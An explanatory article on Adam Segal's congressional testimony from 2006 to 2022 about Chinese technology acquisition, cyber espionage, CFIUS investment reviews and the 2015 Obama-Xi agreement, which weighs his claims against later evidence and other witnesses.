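# Adam Segal's congressional testimony on China, technology and cybersecurity

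## Who Adam Segal is and where he testified

Adam Segal is a political scientist who studies Chinese technology policy and conflict in cyberspace. He holds the Ira A. Lipman chair in emerging technologies and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a private research and membership organization, and directs its Digital and Cyberspace Policy program. Between 2006 and 2022, he testified at least six times before the U.S. Congress or a commission that advises it. His subjects included China's high-technology firms, foreign investment, the theft of trade secrets by hackers, and the rules of the internet.

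### Career

Segal studied China and arms control before he turned to cybersecurity. He has a BA and a PhD in government from Cornell and a master's degree in international relations from Tufts, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Adam Segal*, a short biography for a hearing in 2022. Before CFR he worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, where he wrote about missile defense, nuclear weapons and Asian security. He has also been a visiting scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Communist Chinese Cyber-Attacks, Cyber-Espionage and Theft of American Technology* (2011), the official record of a hearing that year, he says Chinese ministry staff were starting to rehearse their arguments about cyberspace in conversations with him.

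His three books follow the same progression. *Digital Dragon* (2003) is about high-technology enterprises in China. *Advantage* (2011) examines how American innovation can withstand competition from Asia, and Segal drew on it in both statements he submitted that year. *The Hacked World Order* (2016) is about how states fight, trade and manipulate one another through computer networks. He also directed four CFR task force reports, according to *Adam Segal*, a biography from CISAC, Stanford's center for international security. *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet* and *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* are about the internet; the other two are *Chinese Military Power* and *Innovation and National Security*.

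Segal served in the State Department under President Biden and led the work on the administration's International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy. Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar, described this role when introducing him in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025). His February 2022 biography does not list the job, and he was directing the CFR program again by the January 2025 interview, so he served in government at some point between those dates. He therefore spoke as an outside expert at all six hearings. CFR takes no institutional positions, and his 2011 statements carry a notice that he is solely responsible for the opinions in them.

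### What a prepared statement is, and who hears it

A prepared statement is the written testimony a witness submits for the record, usually longer than what he says aloud. In *Opening Statement of Carolyn Bartholomew*, Bartholomew (2006) told the witnesses at Segal's first hearing that they had eight minutes to speak, and that their written remarks could run to ten pages and would go on the website. House subcommittees allow about five minutes. Witnesses then take questions, and their answers also enter the official transcript.

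Segal's written and spoken testimony do not always match. In his written testimony for the April 2011 hearing, *Innovation, Espionage, and Chinese Technology Policy*, Segal (2011) gave U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, a deterrent role but did not elaborate. At the hearing, he said that raising the cost to Chinese hackers would probably "involve some forms of active defense", a loose term for measures that go beyond blocking an intruder. He also wrote that Chinese officials who wanted innovation to come from markets and start-ups *should* be sympathetic to the case against a technology policy that relied on stolen secrets. When he spoke, he said he suspected they were, "although I have no evidence".

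Segal testified before two kinds of body with very different powers. One was the congressional subcommittee, a small group of elected members who handle one area of law or oversight. A subcommittee can draft and amend a bill, but the bill then needs the approval of the full committee and both chambers, and normally the president's signature. Segal's December 2017 hearing was part of that process. In the published transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment* (2018), chairman Andy Barr calls the session the beginning of the committee's study of foreign investment reviews. Robert Pittenger, a member of the subcommittee, had already worked out a reform bill with Senator John Cornyn. The same subcommittee held a hearing on that bill four months after Segal's, according to the title page of the House Committee on Financial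 Services' *H.R. 4311, The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2018). The April 2011 hearing was an oversight session that did not concern a bill. Its chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, asked his questions during the ten minutes before a vote on the House floor.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) in October 2000 to monitor and investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The Commission reports to Congress every year and recommends laws or administrative action, but it cannot draft law, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. Its hearings resemble congressional ones and take place in the same Senate office buildings, but commissioners run them, and members of Congress may appear as witnesses. The agenda in the Commission's *China's Military Modernization and U.S. Export Controls*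 (2006) lists Senator Lindsey Graham and four representatives as speakers on the opening panel.

### The hearings

Segal testified before the Commission on four of the six occasions. The first was five years before the House hearing on cyber espionage. In that testimony, *The Civilian High-technology Economy*, Segal (2006) described how Chinese firms had grown out of state laboratories and what still held them back, which had little to do with hacking. The most recent testimony in the table is from the hearing recorded in the Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), where he sat on the panel about American responses.

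| Date | Body | Title of the hearing | Segal's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2006 | The Commission | China's Military Modernization and U.S. Export Controls | China's civilian technology sector and its value to the military |
| 15 April 2011 | House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations | Communist Chinese Cyber-Attacks, Cyber-Espionage and Theft of American Technology | Cyber espionage as a part of Chinese technology policy |
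| 15 June 2011 | The Commission | China's Five Year Plan, Indigenous Innovation and Technology Transfers, and Outsourcing | Chinese technology policy and its effect on American innovation |
| 14 December 2017 | House Financial Services Subcommittee on Monetary Policy and Trade | Examining the Operations of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | China's acquisition of technology and the reform of investment reviews |
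| 13 March 2020 (in writing) | The Commission | A "China Model?" Beijing's Promotion of Alternative Global Norms and Standards | China's approach to governing the internet |
| 17 February 2022 | The Commission | China's Cyber Capabilities: Warfare, Espionage, and Implications for the United States | U.S. responses to Chinese cyber operations |

Official accounts of Segal's 2020 testimony conflict. According to his 2022 biography, he testified at the Commission's roundtable in April 2020. But according to the Commission's event page, *A "China Model?"* (2020), the hearing scheduled for 13 March was cancelled because the Sergeant at Arms had restricted access to the Capitol complex, and the Commission accepted the testimony in writing. The online roundtable on 27 April focused on the first panel, whose members were Nadège Rolland, David Shullman and Elizabeth Economy. Segal was on the third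 panel, on technological competition and standards, so he almost certainly contributed only a written statement. The Commission published a single transcript file for the cancelled hearing and the roundtable, which may be why the biography merges them.

There is a smaller discrepancy over the title of the June 2011 hearing. The Commission's 2020 biography, *Adam Segal*, lists it as "China's Innovation and Industrial Policy". The table uses the title on the front of Segal's own statement, *Chinese Technology Policy and American Innovation* (2011), which also gives the exact date.

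Segal usually explained China to people who knew more about something else. In 2017 three of the other four witnesses were former officials with direct experience of investment reviews, and he told the subcommittee that he was there to provide context for what Chinese actors were doing. In April 2011 he was the mildest speaker at the hearing. Rohrabacher opened by saying that the Chinese government "has defined us as the enemy", and another witness, Edward Timperlake, had co-written a book called *Showdown: Why China Wants War with the United States*. When asked about cooperation with Beijing, Segal said he did not fundamentally disagree with the panel's bad news but would try to offer "a glimmer of hope".

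### Two kinds of espionage

American officials classify state hacking by its purpose. Political espionage is spying on governments and militaries for national security, and they treat it as something all states do, including the United States. They condemn commercial cyber espionage, which is hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the benefit of companies. The distinction depends on who benefits rather than who is hacked, so copying a fighter design from a private contractor for an air force is political espionage, while copying a chemical process to help a manufacturer in the hacker's own country undersell the inventor is commercial espionage.

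The 2015 agreement depends on the distinction between commercial and political espionage. Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither country would conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber espionage, but they did not restrict political espionage. Four years earlier, this distinction was nearly absent from the House hearing. Rohrabacher grouped together stolen State Department passwords, attacks on the F-35 fighter program and the theft of commercial technology. Segal's statement focused on companies, including Google, DuPont and General Electric, but did not treat their losses as a separate kind of offense.

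The distinction is also hard to apply in practice because much technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Segal told the Commission in 2006 that advances in commercial technology reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, because the army can buy more sophisticated civilian products and because skills move from civilian industry into defense production. By 2017 he was describing a deliberate policy under President Xi Jinping to integrate the civilian and defense economies. A stolen chip design might then serve both a phone maker and a missile program, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one it was stolen for.

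The United States has not always observed the ban on commercial espionage that it now promotes. Pat Choate, an economist who testified beside Segal in April 2011, told the subcommittee that from 1790 to about 1838 the country "literally stole everything that we could", and that any developing country would feel obliged to do almost the same. Choate was arguing for better defenses, but this history is also a reason to see the ban as a norm that Washington is trying to establish, which other governments may or may not accept.

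Applying the distinction requires attribution, which means identifying, often publicly, who was behind a cyber operation. Tracing an attack to computers in China is only a start, since the hacker may be a criminal, a contractor or an officer of the PLA or the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service. In 2011 Segal listed companies that had lost data since January 2010 but added that it was uncertain how many of the attacks came from China. He wrote that the state tolerated much Chinese hacking, encouraged it in many instances and directed it in some cases of espionage. Technical evidence about a break-in may not distinguish between these degrees of responsibility. Governments can also know more than they announce. Rohrabacher began the hearing with a Reuters report, published that morning, about secret State Department cables. One of the cables had traced a series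 of attacks to a particular PLA unit two years before.

### Technology and investment

Technology transfer is the passing of know-how from one firm or country to another, by sale, investment, legal pressure or theft. Much of it is lawful and welcome to both sides. In his 2006 statement, Segal credits joint ventures with foreign companies for a widespread transfer of technology and management skills to China. The complaints are about transfers through pressure and theft. In April 2010, for instance, Beijing ordered several high-tech companies to hand over the encryption codes for products such as smart cards and internet routers if they wanted to be listed in the government's purchasing catalog.

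Behind such orders lay indigenous innovation (*zizhu chuangxin*), China's policy, set out in a 2006 plan, of developing its own core technologies and depending less on foreign ones. In March 2006 Segal still translated the phrase as "independent innovation"; by 2011 he was using the term that stuck. The plan included a numerical target. It measured dependence as

spending on technology imports ÷ (domestic research and development spending + spending on technology imports)

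and called for a figure of 30 percent or less by 2020. Segal put it at 50 percent in 2011, which means that China was then spending as much on imported technology as on its own research. To reach 30 percent it would have to spend about 2.3 times as much on research as on imports. The measure counts money going in, and it could improve without a single useful invention. Segal advised the Commission to think of indigenous innovation as an objective more than a specific set of policies, because Beijing could drop one policy under foreign pressure and pursue the same goal with another.

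Chinese companies can also acquire technology by investing in the firms that own it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. President Ford set up the committee in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing heavily in the United States. Congress gave the president power to block deals in 1988, amid worry about Japanese purchases. The Treasury leads the committee, which includes several other departments. The Director of National Intelligence rates the threat from each deal as low, medium or high. The member agencies then clear the deal, negotiate conditions to reduce the risk (mitigation) or propose that the president block it.

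Alan Estevez, who had represented the Defense Department on CFIUS, told the House Committee on Financial Services how he had judged cases. He looked at the buyer's country, the company itself, the commodity or technology for sale, and whether the target was near a sensitive military site. Concern about two or more of these usually led to at least some conditions. CFIUS acts only when there is a transaction, while export controls on goods, software and know-how leaving the country apply whether or not anyone is buying a company. By the time Segal testified, CFIUS was short of staff. It had about 250 cases in 2017, and Barr said reviews were up about 40 percent from the year before.

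Cyber sovereignty is China's principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. A government that holds this principle may censor foreign websites or require companies to keep data in the country, and may regard outside criticism as interference. American policy has favored a single open network across borders. The title of Segal's task force report reflects this position with the phrase "open, global, secure, and resilient internet".

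### His main claims

Segal described Chinese hacking for trade secrets as one part of a long state effort to end dependence on foreign technology, alongside industrial policy and support for start-ups. He doubted that top-down planning would make China innovative. He thought outside pressure could change China's conduct only slowly, and would work best when governments and companies acted together. He therefore argued that the United States should put most of its effort into defending its own networks and keeping its research, capital and immigration systems strong. He supported closer scrutiny of Chinese investment but warned that broad restrictions would hurt American innovation, because the two countries' technology systems had become intertwined.

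## How China acquires technology, and what the United States should restrict

In April 2011 Segal told a House subcommittee that cyber espionage was one way China pursued the main goal of its 2006 plan, to depend less on foreign technology. The plan's drafters wrote that "we cannot buy true core technologies in key fields", and they wanted China to be a world leader in science by 2050. Resentment over royalties was part of the motive. Two months later Segal told the Commission about complaints in the Chinese press over phone keypads. Foreign companies owned the technology for entering Chinese characters and collected a payment on every phone sold in the country.

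### Three overlapping tracks

Segal sorted China's methods into three tracks. The first was industrial policy, in which officials choose sectors and pay for research. The 2006 plan included "megaprojects" in high-end chips, moon exploration and nanotechnology. Officials also pressured foreign companies. In 2009 Beijing announced that products in the government's purchasing catalog had to contain indigenous innovation and no foreign intellectual property. Segal pointed out that no high-tech product could meet this requirement, because companies in many countries contribute to each one.

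The second track, which he called innovation strategy, worked from the bottom up. It copied Silicon Valley and the Route 128 corridor near Boston, with start-ups, venture capital and links between universities and companies. At least eight provisions of the 2006 plan concerned small and medium-sized technology firms, and the government cut taxes for those that spent heavily on research.

The third way China acquired technology was theft, by hackers or in person. U.S. prosecutors had recently charged Chinese nationals with stealing radiation-hardened microchips and precision navigation devices.

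A single company could move between tracks. A professor might found a firm to sell his research and then, as it grew, take money from the 863 Program, a state fund for high technology. Theft was harder to connect to the other two tracks, and Segal conceded that some of the connection was speculative. He cited a *New York Times* report that Chinese nationals had applied for government money to develop technologies stolen from American companies. He also cited *Shadows in the Cloud*, a 2010 investigation of a hacking network, which traced some of the stolen information to "some entity of the Chinese government". These cases are stronger evidence that the state sometimes benefited from theft than that it planned theft as part of its technology policy.

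### WAPI and the uses of pressure

Segal's best example of successful pressure on Beijing is a dispute over wireless networking. In December 2003 the Chinese government announced that every wireless product sold in China would have to use WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a domestic rival to the WiFi standard. A government agency had chosen WAPI without consulting any Chinese or foreign companies. Citing national security, Beijing refused to share an algorithm that WAPI used, and it licensed only twenty-four Chinese vendors to develop the standard. Intel and other foreign chipmakers would therefore have had to work with one of these vendors and transfer technology to Chinese companies.

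The chipmakers refused and threatened to stop selling wireless chips in China. Secretary of State Colin Powell, Commerce Secretary Don Evans and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick then signed a letter that implicitly threatened a case at the World Trade Organization, and Beijing backed down.

Companies rarely stood together as they did over WAPI. Segal wrote that American firms complained about piracy in private, but none wanted to be the named complainant in a case against China. They feared that local officials would fine them for invented safety violations, refuse them building permits or subsidize their competitors. The threat over WAPI also worked because China still needed foreign chips. That leverage shrinks as indigenous innovation succeeds, so the WAPI dispute is a poor guide to what pressure can achieve once China is more self-sufficient.

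China also kept the underlying goal. It soon turned from technical standards to government purchasing, and Segal compared American policy to a game of whac-a-mole. At a summit in January 2011, China promised to separate its purchasing from its innovation policy. Five months later, Segal thought it was too early to tell whether China would keep the promise.

### Allies inside China

Segal hoped that some of the pressure could come from within China. Part of the bureaucracy preferred the second track and wanted better protection for intellectual property, and Chinese companies expanding abroad had reason to fear a home market cut off from the world. He argued that these groups should also oppose espionage, because a firm that relies on stolen secrets loses the ability, and eventually the desire, to invent.

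Segal had doubts about how much the reformers could achieve. In his prepared statement he called their strength against the supporters of industrial policy and espionage "an open question", and in June he wrote that they seemed to be in the minority. At the April hearing, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, he added that even the reformers held the "techno-nationalist" view, wanted to reduce dependence on the West, and disagreed with their opponents only about the method.

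### The harder line in 2011

The other witnesses in April 2011 saw little point in looking for allies in Beijing. Richard Fisher, a specialist on the Chinese military, said everything China's leaders had done in military strategy since the 1989 Tiananmen uprising served to protect their own power. He expected them to negotiate only once they felt strong enough to rewrite the rules. Chairman Rohrabacher argued that what happens in peacetime determines the balance of power. Technology that Americans sell to China can be as dangerous as technology that hackers steal if China's government regards the United States as an enemy and combines civilian with military industry.

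Fisher said, for example, that a Chinese company was building copies of the Humvee for China's army, and that the air force had taken over two Boeing 737s and used them to develop cruise missiles. Boeing had sold the airliners, so obtaining them required no hacking. Segal's three tracks did not cover this kind of acquisition well, though he had described the military value of civilian technology to the Commission in 2006.

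Pat Choate, the economist on the panel, thought the United States was giving much of its technology away. The Patent Office receives about 500,000 applications a year and publishes many of them online, including the inventor's best method of making the product. Choate said that hackers could use the applications to identify the companies doing the most advanced research, and then break into their computers. The government can keep a patent secret, but it had issued only 86 secrecy orders in the previous year, about 60 of them for atomic research at national laboratories. Meanwhile, other departments were restricting exports of some of the same technologies. Choate was right that these policies conflicted, but he offered no evidence for his claim that hackers regularly broke into the Patent Office, which he said "we have to assume". Inventors also publish their methods in exchange for a temporary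 monopoly, and broad secrecy would slow American researchers who could no longer read them.

Fisher cited an estimate that cyber espionage cost the United States almost $200 billion a year, more than the $181 billion that an American admiral had just given as the cost of illegal drugs. He wanted the government to publish an annual report on Chinese cyber warfare, like the Pentagon's report on China's military. The case for such a report does not depend on his dollar figure, which was weak. Lewis, a witness at another congressional hearing, wrote that no convincing estimate existed. One study had estimated the cost of economic espionage at perhaps $30 billion a year, and he thought estimates in the hundreds of billions were exaggerated. A company loses sales from a stolen design only if a competitor can use it, and outsiders can seldom observe whether one can. Segal himself quoted a private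 commission's estimate of $300 billion in 2017.

Rohrabacher also asked the panel whether joint ventures with Chinese companies would help or hurt the United States. Choate said that Americans were "giving away our technology". Segal agreed about aerospace, but said that companies in many other industries had already moved to wholly owned subsidiaries and kept their most advanced components out of China. Rohrabacher replied that hackers could still take the plans. Fisher predicted that China would greatly narrow Boeing and Airbus's lead by the end of the decade. China's C919 airliner did not carry commercial passengers until May 2023, and its engines came from an American-French joint venture.

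### What Segal recommended in June 2011

Segal proposed a fuller program in his June statement to the Commission. Abroad, he wanted Washington to keep raising the issue of indigenous innovation at summits, join Japan and the European Union in pressing Beijing, and support Chinese officials and companies who favored open markets. He expected limited results because American leverage was "bound to be small".

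He therefore gave more space to policy at home:

- **Start-ups.** The government should consider reducing or abolishing capital gains tax on investments in new companies.
- **Basic research.** Federal money should replace the research that companies had given up. Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, had stopped basic work on semiconductors in 2008.
- **Riskier projects.** More grants should go to scientists early in their careers and to "well-designed failures", because researchers become cautious when money is short.
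- **Research partnerships.** A tax credit of 20 percent for joint projects among companies, or with universities and federal laboratories, would help keep the results in the country.
- **People.** Universities should train scientists in several disciplines, and skilled immigrants should have easier visas and a smoother path to citizenship.

Segal worried less about Chinese competition than about the damage to American research if companies moved their laboratories to China. American firms there reported rising profits, although 26 percent of those in a 2011 survey said they had already lost business because of China's indigenous innovation policies.

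### Did copying hold China back?

Segal based this program on a forecast that China's approach was "likely to be counterproductive". He said that start-ups unable to raise private capital turned to officials for money. Those officials could identify advanced products only by looking at what already existed, such as the latest Intel processor, so they rewarded copying and reverse engineering. China was filing more patents than any other country, but many covered a new design or appearance, and subsidies had inflated the total. Its own standard for third-generation phones was slower and less stable than the international one. Segal concluded that laboratories and money would not produce the intended results without the rule of law and a culture of individual initiative.

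Segal's later testimony undercut part of this argument. In *Chinese Technology Development and Acquisition Strategy and the U.S Response*, his prepared statement for the December 2017 hearing, Segal (2017) wrote that Chinese firms had benefited over the long term from not paying for their own research or for licenses. He also reported that China had become the second-largest producer of scientific papers and was spending 2.1 percent of its economic output on research, up from the 1.5 percent he had given in 2011. A few weeks later, Kennedy (2018), a specialist on Chinese industrial policy, told the House Financial Services Committee that the policy was "highly wasteful and inefficient" but had been relatively effective at developing technology in China and acquiring it abroad.

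In 2011 the fear in Washington was that China would take American inventions. By 2025 the debate also covered China's own innovation. In February the Commission held a hearing, "Made in China 2025—Who is Winning?", named after China's plan to upgrade its manufacturing. Dohmen (2025), an analyst at Georgetown University, testified there about how China's science and technology system "is driving innovation" in emerging fields. In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research institute that favors a hard line, told a Senate committee that China's strategy still begins with access to other countries' technology, but warned that Americans with new ideas would soon have to build on Chinese systems.

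In 2017 Segal told Congress that China trailed the United States in top-rated artificial intelligence research and patents, but had the advantages of huge data sets, loose privacy rules and government support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones then available to the public. As of December 2026, the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models.

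China has innovated without the legal and political changes that Segal thought necessary, and copying did not prevent it. It is harder to say whether copying slowed China down. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, which fits his second track better than his first, and nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have developed with stronger patents and fewer stolen designs. Copying may help a country catch up but become less useful once there is little left to copy.

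### Chinese investment and the limits of CFIUS

By 2017 Chinese firms were also trying to buy technology on a large scale. Segal cited an estimate that they had bid about $34 billion for American semiconductor companies since 2015. He used Aixtron, a German chip-equipment maker, to explain why reviewers struggled to tell commercial deals from strategic ones. In late 2015 a Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, canceled a large order, and Aixtron's share price fell. Fujian Grand Chip, a fund nominally owned by a private businessman, then offered to buy the company. A subsidiary of China's national chip fund offered a loan for the purchase, and San'an's parent company owned shares in that subsidiary. The United States stopped the sale in 2016.

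Purchases of smaller stakes attracted less attention. The state-backed fund Haiyin Capital bought a minority share of Neurala, an American company developing AI for self-driving cars, robots and drones. It was unclear afterward whether China had access to Neurala's source code. At the time, CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave the foreign investor control.

Segal told the subcommittee to be careful about closing such gaps. The United States had a monopoly on few technologies, and Chinese delegations were going to Israel every week to look for alternatives. The American and Chinese research systems were also closely connected. Google, for example, had announced an AI research center in China the day before the hearing. Segal wanted to restrict only technologies that would threaten America's military edge, not to use restrictions to protect economic competitiveness in general. He admitted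 that this line is difficult to draw for AI, because the technology in a self-driving car differs little from that in a self-driving tank.

Segal recommended that CFIUS reform be a small part of the response, because much technology reached China without any purchase. General Motors, for example, reportedly could not get Chinese subsidies for buyers of its Volt hybrid until it shared engineering knowledge with a local joint venture. Segal considered trade policy a better tool against such demands. In his spoken answers, he also called for reciprocity, since China kept several high-tech sectors closed to American investors. He criticized proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation and other research agencies.

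Second, he recommended acting with allies, although past attempts at joint controls on dual-use technology gave him little confidence. Finally, he said that CFIUS needed more capacity to handle more cases, find out who was behind each investment, and consult academics and companies about which new technologies might matter to the military.

In the transcript from the House Committee on Financial Services, all five witnesses asked for more resources, but they disagreed about joint ventures abroad. Alan Estevez, formerly of the Defense Department, wanted CFIUS to have authority over ventures that might transfer sensitive technology. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, and Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, preferred to use export controls, which apply whether or not there is a deal. Wolf said the hard part was identifying the dangerous technology,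 and that CFIUS would face the same problem if its authority were expanded. Segal did not take a side on this question.

### What became law

Congress had last overhauled CFIUS in 2007, after a Dubai company's bid to run operations at six American ports drew wide attention to the committee. CFIUS had often worked in relative obscurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018). The new bill would have extended reviews to certain outbound transactions, investments that were not purely passive, and purchases and leases of real estate, according to Vote Smart's copy of a committee press release, *Subcommittee Examines Proposed CFIUS Legislation* (2018).

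President Trump signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in August 2018. The law let CFIUS review some minority investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some property deals near military sites. Congress dropped the provision on outbound transactions, so Kimmitt and Wolf largely prevailed on joint ventures. At the same time, Congress passed a new export control law that required the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and to propose joint controls on them to other countries.

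The two laws also did much of what Segal had asked for. They gave CFIUS new funding, filing fees, hiring powers and a formal process for exchanging information with allies. Some investors with foreign government backing now had to report their deals, which addressed his concern about hidden ownership. His testimony probably had little to do with these changes, because Robert Pittenger and John Cornyn had drafted their bill before he spoke and every witness supported more resources. The law did not require reciprocity from China, and Pittenger had told the hearing that his bill would not make CFIUS consider it.

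President Biden ordered limits on American investment in China in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and requires investors to report others. Segal warned in 2017 that American research centers and business partnerships in China were inadvertently speeding up its military modernization, but he did not propose restrictions on outbound investment. The rule's short list of technologies fits his advice to keep controls narrow. But the rule is largely unilateral, so companies in other countries may provide the money instead.

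Since then policy has moved away from his narrow approach. In February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum that promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries. It also called for using CFIUS to keep Chinese investors out of several sectors, including agriculture, which is only weakly linked to America's military edge. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Financial Services (2025) held a hearing on investment security that July. In December 2025 Congress wrote the limits on outbound investment into law and added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations.

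## Whether China can be made to stop hacking for trade secrets

In 2011 Segal advised American companies to plan for theft by Chinese hackers, because pressure on Beijing would bring slow and uneven results. He wrote that companies had to accept that they could not make any digital information completely secure, and should aim to manage the risk. He also questioned whether private companies could defend themselves at all against government-backed hackers. Forty defense contractors already belonged to a forum where they shared information about attacks and got help from the Pentagon in return. Segal noted that some people wanted to extend this arrangement to other critical companies, though he did not quite endorse the idea.

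Such sharing depends on companies admitting that they have lost something, and most did not. Segal cited a survey of 1,000 companies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, in which more than half did not investigate security breaches because of the cost. Companies also worried about liability, and he assumed that many kept quiet for fear of angering Beijing. He wrote that when Google announced in January 2010 that hackers apparently in China had attacked it and thirty other technology companies, no other company admitted to being a victim. Adobe did disclose an attack the same day, but nearly all the others said nothing.

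Washington has since moved from urging companies to report cyberattacks to requiring some of them to do so. In March 2022 Congress ordered rules that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. Since December 2023 publicly traded companies have had to disclose attacks that matter to investors. A private start-up outside the infrastructure sectors can still keep the theft of a design secret.

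### The 2015 agreement

Segal's fullest account of American pressure on China is in his February 2022 prepared statement for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Washington at first hesitated to accuse Beijing in public. Officials did not want to reveal how they traced hackers, and they needed China's help with the global recession, Iran and North Korea.

In 2013, the security company Mandiant linked a PLA unit to attacks on 115 companies in the United States, and President Obama confronted President Xi about hacking at a summit in California. In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. An executive order in April 2015 then allowed sanctions on anyone who profited from cyber theft. That summer, news reports suggested that the administration was about to sanction Chinese state-owned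 companies and senior officials, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China soon reached similar agreements with Australia, Canada and Britain.

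The wording left a lot of room for a government to deny that it knew what a contractor was doing, or to say that it wanted a stolen design for its military. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Mandiant, gave the Commission an example of the first problem in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2022). U.S. prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers in 2020 with stealing for their own profit while getting help from MSS officers. Vanderlee thought this might violate the agreement, but the hackers' status as freelancers made the case harder to argue.

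### Did the agreement work?

The best-known evidence that it did comes from FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time. FireEye's count of network compromises by the China-based groups it tracked fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

But the presidents made their agreement 31 months into that 39-month period, and Segal noted that the decline appeared to have started earlier. China was reorganizing its military hackers at the time, which may have reduced their activity as much as American pressure did. A security company can also count only the intrusions it finds, so some of the decline may reflect hackers getting better at hiding. The agreement covered only commercial cyber espionage, but the total Segal cited did not separate hacking by purpose, so even a perfect count would not show how many compromises violated the agreement.

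By 2018 Chinese groups were clearly targeting aerospace, semiconductor and information technology companies again. Segal offered two explanations, first published that year with Lorand Laskai. One is that Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage. It had already planned to move the work from the People's Liberation Army to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, and it benefited diplomatically from the temporary lull. The other is that Beijing might have kept its promise to stop for longer if relations with the United States had not soured. Once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked technology sales, Chinese leaders may have seen little to gain from keeping the promise.

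The timing favors the first explanation. According to Vanderlee, an indictment alleges that a group working for the MSS stole commercial secrets in October 2015, a month after the agreement. In April 2017, before the tariffs, the accounting firm PwC described another group's campaign against technology service providers. These cases make it hard to believe that China stopped completely and then started again in response to American trade policy. They do not rule out the second explanation, because some hackers may have held back until relations got worse.

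### Why indictments did not deter

After the agreement failed, the Justice Department brought more indictments. Segal listed seven brought between November 2017 and July 2021, for hacking targets such as the credit bureau Equifax and researchers working on COVID-19. He concluded that the indictments had neither deterred nor slowed Chinese operations. Most of the accused live in China and will never be tried in the United States.

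Washington also asked its allies to join in blaming China. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two members of APT10 over Cloud Hopper, the hacking campaign that PwC had described. ("APT", for advanced persistent threat, is the security industry's label for a skilled and usually state-backed group.) The hackers had broken into companies such as IBM and Hewlett Packard that run computer systems for others, in order to reach their customers. Thirteen other countries joined the accusation or expressed concern. The European Union waited almost five months to issue a statement, which did not name China, and took more than a year and a half to impose travel restrictions on two of the hackers.

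NATO first took part in a joint attribution of hacking to China in July 2021, after an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, but it only acknowledged its members' statements that China was responsible. Segal thought joint attribution helped bring allies together and might eventually lead to joint punishment. He did not expect it to change Beijing's behavior, because many allies depended on trade with China and feared retaliation.

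Vanderlee had evidence that exposure used to work better. Two Chinese groups, APT1 and APT3, appeared to cease operations after indictments in 2014 and 2017. APT10 went quiet for about two years after its members were charged in 2018, then returned. After the September 2020 charges against APT41, Mandiant saw only a lull, and the group was active again by the summer of 2021. Adam Kozy, another witness, told the Commission that APT41 had barely paused for two weeks. He relied on an unnamed source, while Mandiant could report only what it had observed, so both may be right. Even the early successes are uncertain, because a group that disappears may have sent its hackers to work under another name.

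*The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) offers a broader defense of indictments and sanctions. It accepts that they do not necessarily stop hostile operations but argues that they build deterrence over time by raising costs, exposing hackers and strengthening norms. This claim is weaker than the one Segal rejected and harder to test, because it could be true even if the number of attacks kept rising.

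### What Segal proposed instead

Segal told the Commission that the United States should stop expecting China to accept a ban on commercial cyber espionage. He proposed three other approaches:

- **Disruption.** The military should rely on persistent engagement, its policy since 2018 of continually disrupting hostile hackers at their source. In theory, this makes hacking harder and gradually teaches each side what the other will tolerate.
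- **Penalties for beneficiaries.** The Treasury should sanction companies, universities and individuals who benefit from stolen intellectual property. The Commerce Department could bar companies that benefit from buying American technology.
- **Defense.** The government should help small companies protect themselves, and counterintelligence agencies should identify the companies most at risk. Start-ups in AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and telecommunications were unlikely to know about the threat or to have the money to deal with it.

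Other witnesses that day saw problems with each of these. Jacquelyn Schneider, a fellow at the Hoover Institution who studies military cyber strategy, supported operations against Chinese hackers but found no public evidence that the United States had used them to degrade the PLA's capabilities. Segal cited only a suggestion by John Bolton, the former national security adviser, that it had. Schneider also complained that the Pentagon could not measure success. Its cyber force had about 6,000 people, compared with estimates of up to 60,000 in the PLA, and she doubted that the American force could both counter daily theft and prepare for a war.

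She also wanted the United States to threaten credible retaliation, including military force, but only for cyberattacks that cause violent harm to civilians or endanger control of nuclear weapons. To counter the theft of secrets such as chip designs, she instead proposed degrading China's operations and making American networks harder to enter.

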